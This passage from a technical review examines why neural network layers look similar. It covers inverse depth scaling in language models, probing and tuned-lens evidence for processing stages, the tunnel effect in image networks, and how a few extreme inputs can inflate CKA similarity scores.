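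A negative cosine shows that an update helps, but not that two updates help in the same way, since layers doing quite different computations could each lower the loss. So Jastrzębski and colleagues tested repetition directly by running the last layer 20 more times with its output scaled down. Accuracy rose from 43% to 53% on the roughly 51 test images that the network had nearly classified the other way, a gain of about five images. The loss on the whole test set got worse.

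They also trained networks in which the later layers of each stage shared one set of weights. This failed until they gave each repetition its own normalisation. The shared 110-layer network then had 6.6% error, compared with 7.0% for an ordinary network with as many parameters and 6.1% for an unshared network of the same depth. Repeating a layer therefore gave a little under half the benefit of adding new layers.

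The early layers behaved differently. In two of the four designs, the first few changed the representation a lot, and deleting the first one ruined the network's performance. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that residual networks build new representations early and refine them later.

### Three ways to use depth

These papers explained why deletions do so little harm, but they gave no formula for how much a network gains from extra layers. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, supplied one for language models. They distinguish three regimes:

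- In compositional assembly, each layer builds more abstract features from those of the layer before.
- In procedural assembly, the layers are successive small steps along one smooth path, as when a computer solves a differential equation by taking short time steps.
- In ensemble averaging, every layer makes a noisy estimate of the same overall change, and the errors partly cancel.

The regimes predict different things about a network of $L$ layers:

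| Regime | Updates in deeper networks | Neighbouring updates | Loss due to limited depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional assembly | Early layers stay the same, new ones follow | No fixed relation | Depends on the data |
| Procedural assembly | All shrink | Point in similar directions | Falls as $1/L^3$ after full training |
| Ensemble averaging | All shrink | Nearly unrelated | Falls as $1/L$ |

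Compositional assembly also predicts that simple inputs need fewer layers, so their representations should stop changing early. Liu and colleagues tested this on Pythia-410m, a language model with 24 layers, using two million tokens of web text. They measured the angle between each token's representations before and after every layer. The first and last layers turned the representation by close to 90 degrees. Most of the layers in between turned it by about 26 degrees (0.45 radians, or a cosine of 0.90).

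They then clustered the tokens by their full series of 24 angles. One cluster, with 99.6% of the tokens, changed by similar amounts throughout the middle layers. The other 0.4% stopped changing early, but the ones they inspected were the first tokens of documents, which are not especially simple. Qwen-2.5 and OPT models gave similar results, although in OPT several of the last layers, not just the final one, seemed to do something different.

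Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. This fits procedural assembly and ensemble averaging better than it fits extra layers adding further levels of abstraction. However, deeper Pythia models are mostly wider too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Neighbouring updates were at large angles to each other, which is evidence against a smooth path.

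### Why averaging gives a loss of 1/depth

Let $T$ be the change that the similar layers should together make to a token's representation. Under ensemble averaging, each of the $L$ layers adds $1/L$ of its own estimate of $T$, and the estimate has an error $\varepsilon_l$:

$$u_l = \frac{T + \varepsilon_l}{L}$$

Each layer therefore contributes an error of order $1/L$. Adding up all the updates gives

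$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} u_l = T + e, \qquad e = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \varepsilon_l$$

If all the errors pointed the same way, $e$ would be as long as a single $\varepsilon_l$, and depth would bring no benefit. Suppose instead that they are independent, average zero and have mean squared length $\sigma^2$. The cross terms in the square of the sum then vanish on average, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert e \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{L^2} \cdot L\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{L}$$

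so the combined error has a typical length of $\sigma/\sqrt{L}$. The last step is from error to loss. At the ideal representation the loss is at its minimum, where its slope is zero. A small error therefore raises the loss in proportion to its square, which is $\sigma^2/L$.

With $\sigma = 1$, the numbers for 24 and 48 layers are:

| | 24 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Error from one layer | 0.042 | 0.021 |
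| Length of the combined error | 0.204 | 0.144 |
| Its square, proportional to the added loss | 0.042 | 0.021 |

Doubling the depth halves the part of the loss that comes from limited depth. Under procedural assembly, it would cut that part to an eighth. A straight step of length $1/L$ approximates a smooth curve with an error of about $1/L^2$, and $L$ independent errors of this size add up to about $1/L^{3/2}$. This part of the loss would scale as the square of that total, $1/L^3$.

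The same model also shows how removing any one layer can do little harm even when removing the whole group does a lot. Suppose we delete $k$ layers and the outputs of the others don't change. The sum falls short of $T$ by the fraction $k/L$, but it also contains fewer errors. If $T$ and the individual errors have the same length, the loss from the sum's distance from $T$ is proportional to $(k^2 + L - k)/L^2$. With 24 layers, deleting one leaves this loss unchanged, deleting six multiplies it by 2.25 and deleting twelve multiplies it by 6.5. If each layer instead supplied a separate part of $T$ at right angles to the others, the loss from the missing parts would grow only in proportion to $k$.

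### The fit to Chinchilla

Liu and colleagues tested the predicted exponent on loss figures for the Chinchilla models, a large set of language models that differ in width, depth and amount of training text. They fitted

$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + L_0$$

where $m$ is the width, $D$ the number of training tokens and $L_0$ the loss that no amount of scaling removes. They left out the 40 models with the highest loss, most of which were in an early phase of training, and kept 203. The depth exponent came out at 1.2 ± 0.3. Since the first and last layers behave differently from the others, they also tried $L - 2$ in place of $L$, which gave 1.1 ± 0.2. The fitted formula was off by 0.4% on average, including on models that they held out.

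An exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 is compatible with averaging and far from the value of 3 for procedural assembly. The estimate is loose, however, because the formula has seven free parameters and depth and width grow together in the models used. Repeating the fit on 200 random resamples of the data gave a mean of 1.01 with a spread of 0.02. This result is hard to reconcile with the main fit, so the main fit's wider range of ± 0.3 is safer to use.

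In a follow-up, *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) fixed the depth exponent at 1 and found that the formula still fit the Chinchilla and Pythia losses well. Because they fixed the exponent, the fit doesn't measure it, and they acknowledge that the Pythia evidence on width and depth is less conclusive. The fit is more useful for estimating how much depth matters. When a given compute budget is used optimally, limited depth accounts for a sixth of the reducible loss, limited width for a third and limited training for half. Doubling only the depth would therefore remove about a twelfth of the reducible loss. The best width is about 64 times the number of layers, but any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%.

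### Teacher and student networks

An exponent near 1 is only indirect evidence, because other mechanisms might also produce it. So Liu and colleagues built small residual networks in which they could control the kind of change the layers had to learn. A fixed "teacher" with 128 layers turned random inputs into output probabilities, and "students" with 6 to 48 layers learned to reproduce those probabilities. The students were as wide as the teacher, so any remaining error had to come from their depth or their training.

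In some experiments, all the teacher's layers had identical weights, so the representation followed a smooth path. In the others, each layer had its own random weights, and the path was as jagged as a random walk. A student with fewer layers cannot follow a jagged path step by step, but each of its layers can approximate the total change over several steps.

With the jagged teacher, the depth exponent was close to 1 in all conditions. The students' updates were similar in size across layers, shrank in inverse proportion to depth and were nearly at right angles to those of neighbouring layers, much as in the language models. With the smooth teacher, the exponent started near 1 and rose to 3 as training converged. Liu and colleagues also gave the students a more accurate stepping scheme, with two MLPs in each layer. This raised the exponent to about 4 for the smooth teacher but left it near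 1 for the jagged one, as expected if only the smooth teacher's students were tracing a curve.

The experiments show that both regimes can arise in ordinary residual networks and that the theory predicts their exponents well. They are weaker evidence about which regime language models are in. When the smooth teacher put nearly all the probability on a few outputs, training became so slow that the exponent was still near 1 at the end. Next-word predictions are often this concentrated, and developers rarely train large models until the loss stops falling. Liu and colleagues reply that their formula describes the loss that remains after training has converged, but the Chinchilla models may not have converged.

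The angles between updates also do not establish whether similar layers repeat one kind of computation. Angles between neighbouring updates were smaller in students of the smooth teacher than in the other students, but they were still far from zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that limited training or symmetries in the network may be why the angles were not closer to zero.

### Do the errors cancel?

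The $1/L$ law holds only if the updates share a common part and their errors are uncorrelated. If updates of length $1/L$ were exactly orthogonal, their sum would have length only $1/\sqrt{L}$, and a very deep network would barely change its input. In the model above, the cosine between two updates is $\lVert T \rVert^2/(\lVert T \rVert^2 + \sigma^2)$, so nearly orthogonal updates imply very inefficient averaging. At a cosine of 0.1, each layer's error would be three times as long as $T$, and after averaging over 24 layers the error would still be 61% as long as $T$.

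Gahtan and Galil found that updates correlate across inputs, which is consistent with the updates sharing a common part. They compared the models with references that kept the measured sizes of the updates but not their correlations, and all sixteen language models had more similar layers than these references. But correlated updates could equally contain correlated errors, which averaging does not remove.

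In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) measured how much a layer's update changes when the layer before it is absent. In seven language models, the change had 52% to 80% of the update's length, compared with 30% to 43% at the earliest checkpoint. This is direct evidence that layers do not work independently, but they could still correct each other's estimates, as Greff and colleagues proposed. The dependence was weaker between layers with more similar representations, so the averaging account may fit aligned groups of layers better than the network as a whole.

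### A possible origin in attention

Why would a network train its layers to make the same estimate many times over? Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, trace this to softmax, the function that turns attention scores into positive weights adding up to 1. Because softmax is nonlinear, it can put almost all the weight on a few tokens. They compared it with linear attention, which uses the raw scores. (Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the 2026 paper that reported the $1/L$ law.)

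In one experiment, small transformers received a series of labelled examples and a new query. In the easy task, the right answer was the label of the example most similar to the query. One layer of softmax attention solved this completely, so further layers did not improve the result. Linear attention needed many layers, and the rate of improvement depended on how unevenly the data varied in different directions.

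In the hard task, the answer was the average label of the two most similar examples. Linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax attention, the loss kept falling as layers were added, with an exponent close to 1 for every type of data tested. To answer exactly, a layer would have to give the two most similar examples a weight of one half each and all others zero, which softmax can hardly do for every query. Each layer errs in a somewhat different way, so the average of their outputs is better than any single layer's output.

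For this model, Peng and colleagues derived an exact formula that doesn't assume independent errors. Let $A$ be the mean squared error of a single layer's prediction, and $C$ the mean product of the errors of two different layers. The squared error of the average of $L$ predictions contains $L$ terms of the first kind and $L(L-1)$ of the second, so

$$\text{loss} = \frac{L A + L(L-1)\,C}{L^2} = C + \frac{A - C}{L}$$

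Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between layers, so the errors they share keep the loss from falling below some value $C$. If $C$ were a tenth of $A$, going from 24 to 48 layers would reduce the loss by 14% instead of 50%. A fit like the one to Chinchilla would include $C$ in $L_0$ and still give an exponent of 1, so the law can hold even if the layers' errors are partly correlated.

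Peng and colleagues point out that the formula does not imply the law on its own, because $A$ and $C$ could change with depth, but in their experiments both levelled off. The design also favours averaging, because every layer reads the same unchanged examples and the network's output is defined as the mean of the layers' predictions. When Peng and colleagues let the layers update the examples, as real transformers do, the loss still fell roughly as $1/L$ with two examples to average, but with sixteen, extra depth brought no improvement.

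Peng and colleagues do not claim that the mechanism must operate in full language models. It cannot be the only source of the law, because the teacher and student networks produced an exponent of 1 without attention. It also cannot explain the deletion results in image networks, which had no attention either.

### Groups of layers with different roles

Liu and colleagues list several limits of their account. They proposed the formula for the loss based on earlier work and did not derive it from first principles. They cannot rule out another mechanism that would produce the same exponent and angles. Their measurements are also statistical and do not show what any particular layer computes.

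They therefore do not rule out a weaker form of composition, in which a model has several groups of layers with different roles and the layers within a group average their estimates. A deeper model would have larger groups but not more of them, so the loss would still fall as $1/L$.

Liu and colleagues gave Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should be completed with "Seattle". They added noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", and then restored the original representation of one token at one layer. In an earlier group of layers, restoring any of the name's tokens recovered much of the probability of "Seattle". In a later group, restoring the word "downtown" had the same effect. They infer that the earlier group retrieves facts about the landmark and the later group extracts the city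 from them.

Within each group, the recovered probability fluctuated from layer to layer, which they interpret as many layers holding noisy copies of the same information. But restoring a representation brings back everything the residual stream had accumulated by that layer, so even if a single layer had written the fact, restoring any of the next several layers could also recover the answer. The fluctuations are the only sign of repeated estimates. They come from one prompt in one model, because the five smaller models the researchers tried gave "Seattle" a negligible probability even without the noise.

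## The view that a group of similar layers is a stage where features are built

Each layer in an aligned group may instead contribute something different. On this view, the group is a stage of processing in which the network builds a set of features, such as which sense of "bank" a sentence uses, or the fact that three tokens spell a single name. Each layer adds a little to these features, and the next stage depends on all of them. The layers can still look alike, as in the example of twenty updates at right angles. The task changes at the edges of the group, and the representation changes with it.

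This view and the averaging account predict different kinds of damage from deleting a layer. If neighbouring layers average their estimates, deleting one makes all of the network's predictions slightly noisier, whereas if each layer supplies its own features, deleting one harms only the predictions that depend on those features. The stage view also implies that features should become easier to read from layer to layer within a group. It further implies that the layers' work should change at the edges of the bright squares on a heat map, though researchers have tested this implication least.

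### Four stages in language models

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed a detailed version of the view for language models. They studied 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, they intervened on every layer with zero-ablation, which sets the layer's update to zero and so leaves the residual stream unchanged, and with an adjacent swap, which runs layer $l+1$ before layer $l$. They compared the output of each altered model, without retraining it, with that of the intact model on a million tokens of varied text.

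The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. That range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined every model's predictions, spreading the probability thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding that converts token vectors into the form the other layers need, so without it those layers receive inputs unlike any they were trained on. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. In the middle, swapping two layers hurt less than deleting one, which Lad and colleagues take as a sign that some operations can run in either order.

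The robustness of the middle layers is compatible with all three views of aligned groups. Suppose a model keeps 95% of its predictions after losing a layer. The layer may have done nothing, or it may have been one of many that estimate the same change. It may also have been the only source of a feature that one token in twenty needs. An average over a million tokens cannot separate these cases, so the argument for stages has to rest on other measurements. Lad and colleagues offer a set of signatures for each stage:

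| Stage | Proposed function | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Extreme sensitivity to deletion and swapping; attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on context | Probe accuracy rises, but the provisional next-token prediction stays vague |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into likely next tokens | "Prediction neurons" appear; the provisional prediction narrows |
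| Residual sharpening | Remove features that only add noise | "Suppression neurons" appear; MLP updates grow longer |

For the first stage, they gave the models 16-token sequences, half of which ended with a word made of four tokens. An attention head in an early layer of Pythia-2.8B moved information from the beginning of such a word to its last token, but not when the tokens were unrelated. This is fairly direct evidence of what one component does.

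Both kinds of neuron are in the MLPs. A prediction neuron strongly raises the probability of a small set of tokens, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers it. Prediction neurons appear from about halfway through the models and are most common at around 85% of the depth, after which suppression neurons outnumber them. To show that prediction neurons work as an ensemble, Lad and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from the neurons' activations whether the next token ends in "-ing". Classifiers given the activations of several prediction neurons did better than those given only one, and sometimes better than the model itself. This is weak evidence of an ensemble, because classifiers with more inputs usually do better, and these made only a yes-or-no prediction while the model was choosing among all tokens.

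One test of sharpening was to run five consecutive layers twice. Repeating layers from the second half of a model made its predictions more confident, and repeating those at 80% to 90% of the depth even raised benchmark scores. But this result fits the repetition view at least as well as the stage view, because if a layer helps when it runs a second time, its computation is useful to repeat.

An experiment in the appendix fits poorly with the names of the stages. Lad and colleagues swapped layers in Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL and compared their updates with those in the intact model. When an MLP in the feature-engineering stage was moved one place earlier, its update resembled the one normally made at that position more than its own usual update. MLPs in the ensembling stage kept making their usual updates wherever they were placed, and these were nearly at right angles to their neighbours'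 updates. So the layers that supposedly build different features behaved rather alike, while those that supposedly pool the results each did something different. This does not refute the scheme, because an ensemble can have specialised members. The preprint's abstract calls the four stages a "framework", but the published version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), calls them a "hypothesis", which is closer to what the evidence supports.

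### What linear probes measure

Much of the evidence for feature building comes from linear probes. To probe layer $l$, a researcher freezes the network, collects the representations $h_l$ of many inputs whose labels are known, and trains a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ so that

$$p(\text{label} \mid h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_l + b)$$

gives the right labels. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new inputs and repeats the procedure at every layer, which gives a curve of accuracy against depth. For the feature-engineering stage, Lad and colleagues probed for word meaning. The probe had to tell whether two sentences use a word in the same sense, as with the "bank" of a river and a "bank" that someone has robbed. In every model family, accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell.

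Probe accuracy can rise from one layer to the next even when the layers add no information. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the label is whether they are equal. No straight line separates the two cases, so a linear probe does no better than guessing. If the next layer multiplies the coordinates, the probe becomes perfect, although the first representation already determined the label. The layer has only changed the form of the information, but that can still be useful because later layers may need the new form. In a transformer, attention can also give a token's vector information about other tokens that it lacked. By the same reasoning, a fall in probe accuracy does not show that the information is gone.

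A probe also cannot show that the network uses the information the probe finds. A direction in the representation may correlate with the label by accident, or as a by-product of something else, without any later layer depending on it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason probing needs causal tests. One such test removes the direction the probe relies on and checks whether the network's output changes.

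Flat curves are just as easy to misread. If a probe that separates animals from vehicles reaches its maximum accuracy at layer 5, layers 6 to 10 might still learn to tell dogs from wolves while the curve stays flat. The stalled probes of Nguyen and colleagues therefore show that the image's class stopped becoming easier to read inside an aligned group, but not whether other features kept changing there. Ideally, one would probe for many features, including ones that the network's training labels don't cover.

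### Where features are easiest to read

Researchers first mapped the layers of a transformer language model in this way with BERT. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* describes 2019 probing studies by Jawahar and colleagues and by Tenney and colleagues, which found a progression across layers from surface features through syntax to meaning. That order is consistent with a series of stages, but it doesn't show that the later layers compute meaning from the syntax represented in earlier ones.

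In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested newer models, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba. They used each layer's output as a summary of a text for 32 classification, clustering and ranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, with an average gain of between 2 and 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores exaggerates such gains a little, but it would not consistently put the best layer near the middle.

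The pattern supports a division of labour in which the middle layers hold features that are useful for many purposes, and the last layers turn them into the narrower prediction of the next token. It also makes it hard to call the middle layers uninformative, at least as a group. But accuracy averaged over 32 tasks is weak evidence about any one layer in the run, and it would peak in the middle in much the same way whether the layers before the peak added different features or refined the same ones.

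Skean and colleagues also looked for the reason. For the representations of the tokens in a text, they computed an entropy

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of dot products between all pairs of tokens. The entropy is low when the vectors vary along only a few directions. In Pythia it dips sharply in the middle layers, and the dip deepens during training, while the early layers settle quickly. Skean and colleagues interpret this as compression that discards irrelevant detail and keeps what matters. They attribute it to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the ones before it.

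Evidence from vision models partly supports them. AIM, a vision transformer that learns by predicting the next patch of an image, had both the dip in entropy and its highest accuracy at intermediate layers. Four vision transformers trained in other ways became steadily more accurate up to the last layer. However, AIM is only one autoregressive vision model. Skean and colleagues also report that BERT's intermediate layers outperform its last one, even though BERT is not autoregressive and its entropy hardly dips. Compression therefore can't fully explain why the middle layers do well.

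*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning* gave Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B the same reasoning problems in English and in Chinese, French, Spanish or Hindi, and compared the last token's representations at each layer. When the problem was the same but the languages differed, similarity rose in the early layers, stayed high through the middle and fell near the end. When the problems differed but the language was the same, the pattern was reversed. The paper therefore divides the layers into three stages, which it calls conceptualization, reasoning and textualization. The measurements are good evidence that the middle layers represent content largely independently of the language. They don't establish that those layers do the reasoning, since a network could keep the meaning of a problem in a shared form without doing anything to solve it.

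### Provisional predictions

Instead of probing for a label, one can ask which next token a layer's representation already favours. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020) introduced the logit lens for this purpose. It skips all the remaining layers and applies the model's final normalisation and its output matrix $W_U$ directly to an intermediate representation:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}(h_l)$$

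A softmax then turns the result into probabilities. In GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or very simple guesses, and almost never the input token. The post concluded that the model immediately converts its input into a very different form, then smoothly refines it into a prediction.

That description did not hold for every model. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the logit lens often returned the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it systematically favoured some tokens over others. At most layers, the average probabilities it gave to tokens differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differ by less than 0.01 bits. The logit lens can fail because the output matrix is suited to vectors in the form that the last layer produces, and earlier layers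 may represent the same features differently.

Their tuned lens corrects for this with a learned "translator" for each layer, a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Training adjusts the translator until the result comes as close as possible to the model's own final prediction. Because the target isn't the true next token, training doesn't reward the translator for learning information that the model lacks. With the tuned lens, the provisional predictions improved smoothly from layer to layer. In a causal test, Belrose and colleagues identified the directions that most influenced the lens and removed them from the model's representations. These directions also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output. So the lens relies at least partly on features that the model uses.

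Smooth improvement is consistent with layers refining a prediction or building features towards one. Increasingly complex features would also yield better predictions at each layer, because later features lie closer to the answer. A stricter test is whether the translator from one layer works at another. In Pythia-12B it usually did for nearby layers, with only a modest loss of accuracy, and the loss was smaller where the layers had more similar statistics (a rank correlation of −0.78). Neighbouring layers therefore express the provisional prediction in much the same form. However, one would expect this of any layers with similar representations, and each layer could still add something new in a direction that the lens ignores.

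In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to describe the predictions in more detail, running four models on Wikipedia passages. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third at the last layer. By the end, the model had replaced about 80% of these early predictions. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

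The word "guess" may be too strong. Gupta and colleagues reason that without information about the context, the best strategy is to predict common tokens, but this is as true of the translator as of the model. If an early representation contains little about the next token, a well-trained translator will predict common tokens even if nothing in the model favours them. Gupta and colleagues did check the lens for bias. They trained one in which the most common token affected the training a thousand times less often, and that token still dominated the early layers. This makes a simple training artefact less likely, but the safest interpretation is still that the early layers contain little about the next token.

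Their results on depth and difficulty need similar care. Determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. A lens that predicts common words by default will be right early whenever the answer is a common word. But the ordering was similar when they counted the last time a token reached the top rank instead of the first, which an early lucky guess cannot explain. On factual questions, when Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, correctly gave a three-token answer, the first token reached the top rank at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict once the earlier ones are in place, as "York" is after "New".

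Curth, Lawrence and colleagues are more cautious in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*. They used puzzles about family relationships, which get harder as the model has to combine more relationships. In pretrained models, they found only limited evidence that easier puzzles need fewer layers. Some larger models reached plausible answers at earlier layers on the easy puzzles.

The best evidence for distinct stages in this line of work comes from multiple-choice questions. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that the valid options, such as A, B, C and D, rose to the top ranks in the first half of the model, but the choice between them wasn't settled until later. To test this without the lens, they took the last token's representation at one layer while the model was classifying the sentiment of a sentence, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering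 an MMLU question. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered with one of the four letters. In later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". This switch happened near the layer where the lens showed that all the valid options had reached the top ranks, so both methods place the boundary between the two steps at about the same layer. This result is for a particular kind of task, and there is no sign that the same layer is a boundary for ordinary text.

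### The tunnel effect

Image networks provide a strong counterexample to the idea that similar layers build features. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of network on small images and attached a linear probe to every layer. The early layers, which they call the extractor, make the classes linearly separable, and the remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, add little. They put the start of the tunnel at the layer where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. On CIFAR-10 this was layer 4 of a 13-layer perceptron, layer 7 of VGG-19 (a 19-layer network without residual connections) and layer 20 of a 34-layer residual network.

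Representations keep changing inside the tunnel even though probe accuracy stays flat. Images of the same class move closer together, the classes move apart, and the number of directions in which the representations vary appreciably falls to about the number of classes. These changes help very little with the task the network was trained on and harm performance on others. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then probed them for classes from CIFAR-100, accuracy usually peaked just before the tunnel and fell within it. Tunnel layers discard features that a different task would need, which is nearly the opposite of what a group of similar layers should do under the stage view.

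The tunnel was also longer in networks with more spare capacity. In perceptrons of different depths, the tunnel always began at layer 4, so extra layers only lengthened it. Networks with fewer classes to learn had longer tunnels. A shallower VGG network trained from scratch matched the full one if it was at least as deep as the extractor. These results favour the redundancy view. But when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights in a trained VGG-19 to their initial values, performance dropped significantly, so the trained network depended on layers that the task did not require.

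Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, asked how general the effect is. They trained 64 networks, mostly on 100 classes from ImageNet, and fitted 8,604 probes. They measured how much a tunnel harms transfer by taking a probe's accuracy on new classes at the second-to-last layer as a percentage of the best accuracy at any layer. In 39 of the networks this figure was below 80%, which they counted as a strong tunnel, and four networks had practically no tunnel. These proportions don't carry over to networks in general, because many of the 64 were trained on small images and were of the kind that develop tunnels. In eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet, they found only weak tunnels in the two ResNet-50 models and none in the others.

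The variety of the training data affected the tunnel most. With the total number of images fixed at 10,000, going from 10 classes to 100 greatly weakened the tunnel, while more images per class had a small effect. Random cropping and flipping raised the share of transfer accuracy retained from 64% to 78%. Greater depth strengthened the tunnel, as an 11-layer VGG network retained 89% and a 17-layer one retained 69%.

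The two groups also disagree about what tunnel layers do. Each group trained a network on half of a set of classes and then on the other half, saved the layers after each task, and exchanged the tunnels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network and images | First task: own tunnel | First task: other tunnel | Second task: own tunnel | Second task: other tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 (Masarczyk and colleagues) | 92.0 | 92.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
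| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 at 32×32 pixels (Harun and colleagues) | 64.0 | 37.6 | 68.2 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 at 224×224 pixels (Harun and colleagues) | 74.4 | 54.3 | 78.0 | 46.1 |

On CIFAR-10, either tunnel worked for either task, as though it compressed whatever it received. On ImageNet-100, swapping the tunnels lowered accuracy by 20 to 44 percentage points, so those layers had learned something specific to their classes. The two experiments used different networks and different data, so it is unclear which explains the different results. The ImageNet result still shows that the layers after a probe curve nears its ceiling are not always interchangeable.

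Harun and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis and proposed that the extractor lengthens as the training data become more diverse, and takes up the whole network when the data are diverse enough. This fits the heat maps of Jiang and colleagues, which showed a bright square for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 but not for one trained on ImageNet. It also suggests that the redundancy and feature-building views may both be right, for different networks. A network with an easy task finishes building features early and compresses them in the remaining layers, while a network with a demanding task builds features through its last layer.

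### Do stage boundaries match the heat maps?

If groups of similar layers are stages, similarity should drop at the layers where the processing changes. Several papers compare the two. Lad and colleagues computed CKA between all layers of their models, saw squares in the heat maps, and wrote that these reflect the robustness of the middle layers. Masarczyk and colleagues made a CKA map of a perceptron with 12 hidden layers and found that the representation changes a lot in the early layers and little within the tunnel. Both comparisons are by eye, and neither paper locates the changes in processing and the drops in similarity separately and then measures how well they agree.

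Matching boundaries by eye is a lenient test, because a fair resemblance is easy to find when there are three boundaries to match and some freedom in where to draw them. A 24-layer model has 23 places where a boundary could fall, and two boundaries placed at random would lie within two layers of each other about 21% of the time. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that their boundaries are approximate, that several stages may overlap within one layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. Their swapping experiment shows a marked change about halfway through both models, which they interpret as the border between feature engineering and prediction ensembling, but they do not compare its position with an edge on the heat map.

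Probes place the start of the tunnel at different layers depending on which classes they predict. In one of Harun and colleagues' networks, a 17-layer VGG trained on small images, a probe for the training classes reaches 95% of its final accuracy at layer 14, but probes for other classes start to lose accuracy at layer 9. The edge of a bright square can match at most one of these layers.

The edges on a heat map can be misleading too. Belrose and colleagues compared the layers of Pythia-12B by their covariance matrices, which record how the coordinates of the representation vary together. The map had a sharp edge at layer 4, where two coordinates with extremely large variance appear. When they left these out, the edge vanished and the representation changed smoothly with depth.

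In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning*, the layers most similar to their neighbours, 23 to 28 in one example, make up only the last part of what the paper calls the reasoning stage. This group ends near the point where the representations of different languages separate again, as the stage view would predict. But it begins in the middle of the stage, where the comparison between languages shows no change of task. The paper accounts for this by dividing the stage into active and idle layers, a division based on the similarity itself.

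## Whether the similarity comes from a few extreme inputs

A high similarity score might come from only a handful of unusual inputs, or from a single direction in which the representations vary enormously, while the layers change everything else a good deal. A bright square would then be weak evidence for any of the three views of aligned groups, because all three rely on the score reflecting what the layers do to typical inputs.

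### CKA as a sum over components

Principal component analysis splits a layer's centred representations into components. Component $i$ has a weight $\lambda^i$, the amount of variance it explains, and a pattern $u^i$, a unit vector with one entry per input that records where each input lies along the component. In these terms, linear CKA between layers $X$ and $Y$ is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \, (u_X^i \cdot u_Y^j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

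The squared dot product is 1 if two components have the same pattern across the inputs and 0 if their patterns are unrelated. Each pair of components counts in proportion to the product of their weights, so if both layers share a component with a large weight, it counts in proportion to the square of that weight.

Suppose two layers share one component of weight 100, and each also has ten components of weight 1 that are unrelated to those of the other layer. The numerator is $100^2 = 10{,}000$ and the denominator is $10{,}010$, so CKA is 0.999. Without the shared component it is 0. The effect is already strong at much smaller weights:

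| Weight of the shared component | Share of each layer's variance | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 23% | 0.47 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 91% | 0.999 |

A dominant component can come from very few inputs. For example, 999 of 1,000 images might have vectors of length 1 that average to zero at both layers, while the last image has a vector of length 100 at right angles to all the others. Its squared length is 10,000, about ten times the total squared length of the other 999. CKA is then about 0.99 or higher, however differently the two layers arrange those 999 images.

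### The images behind the bright squares

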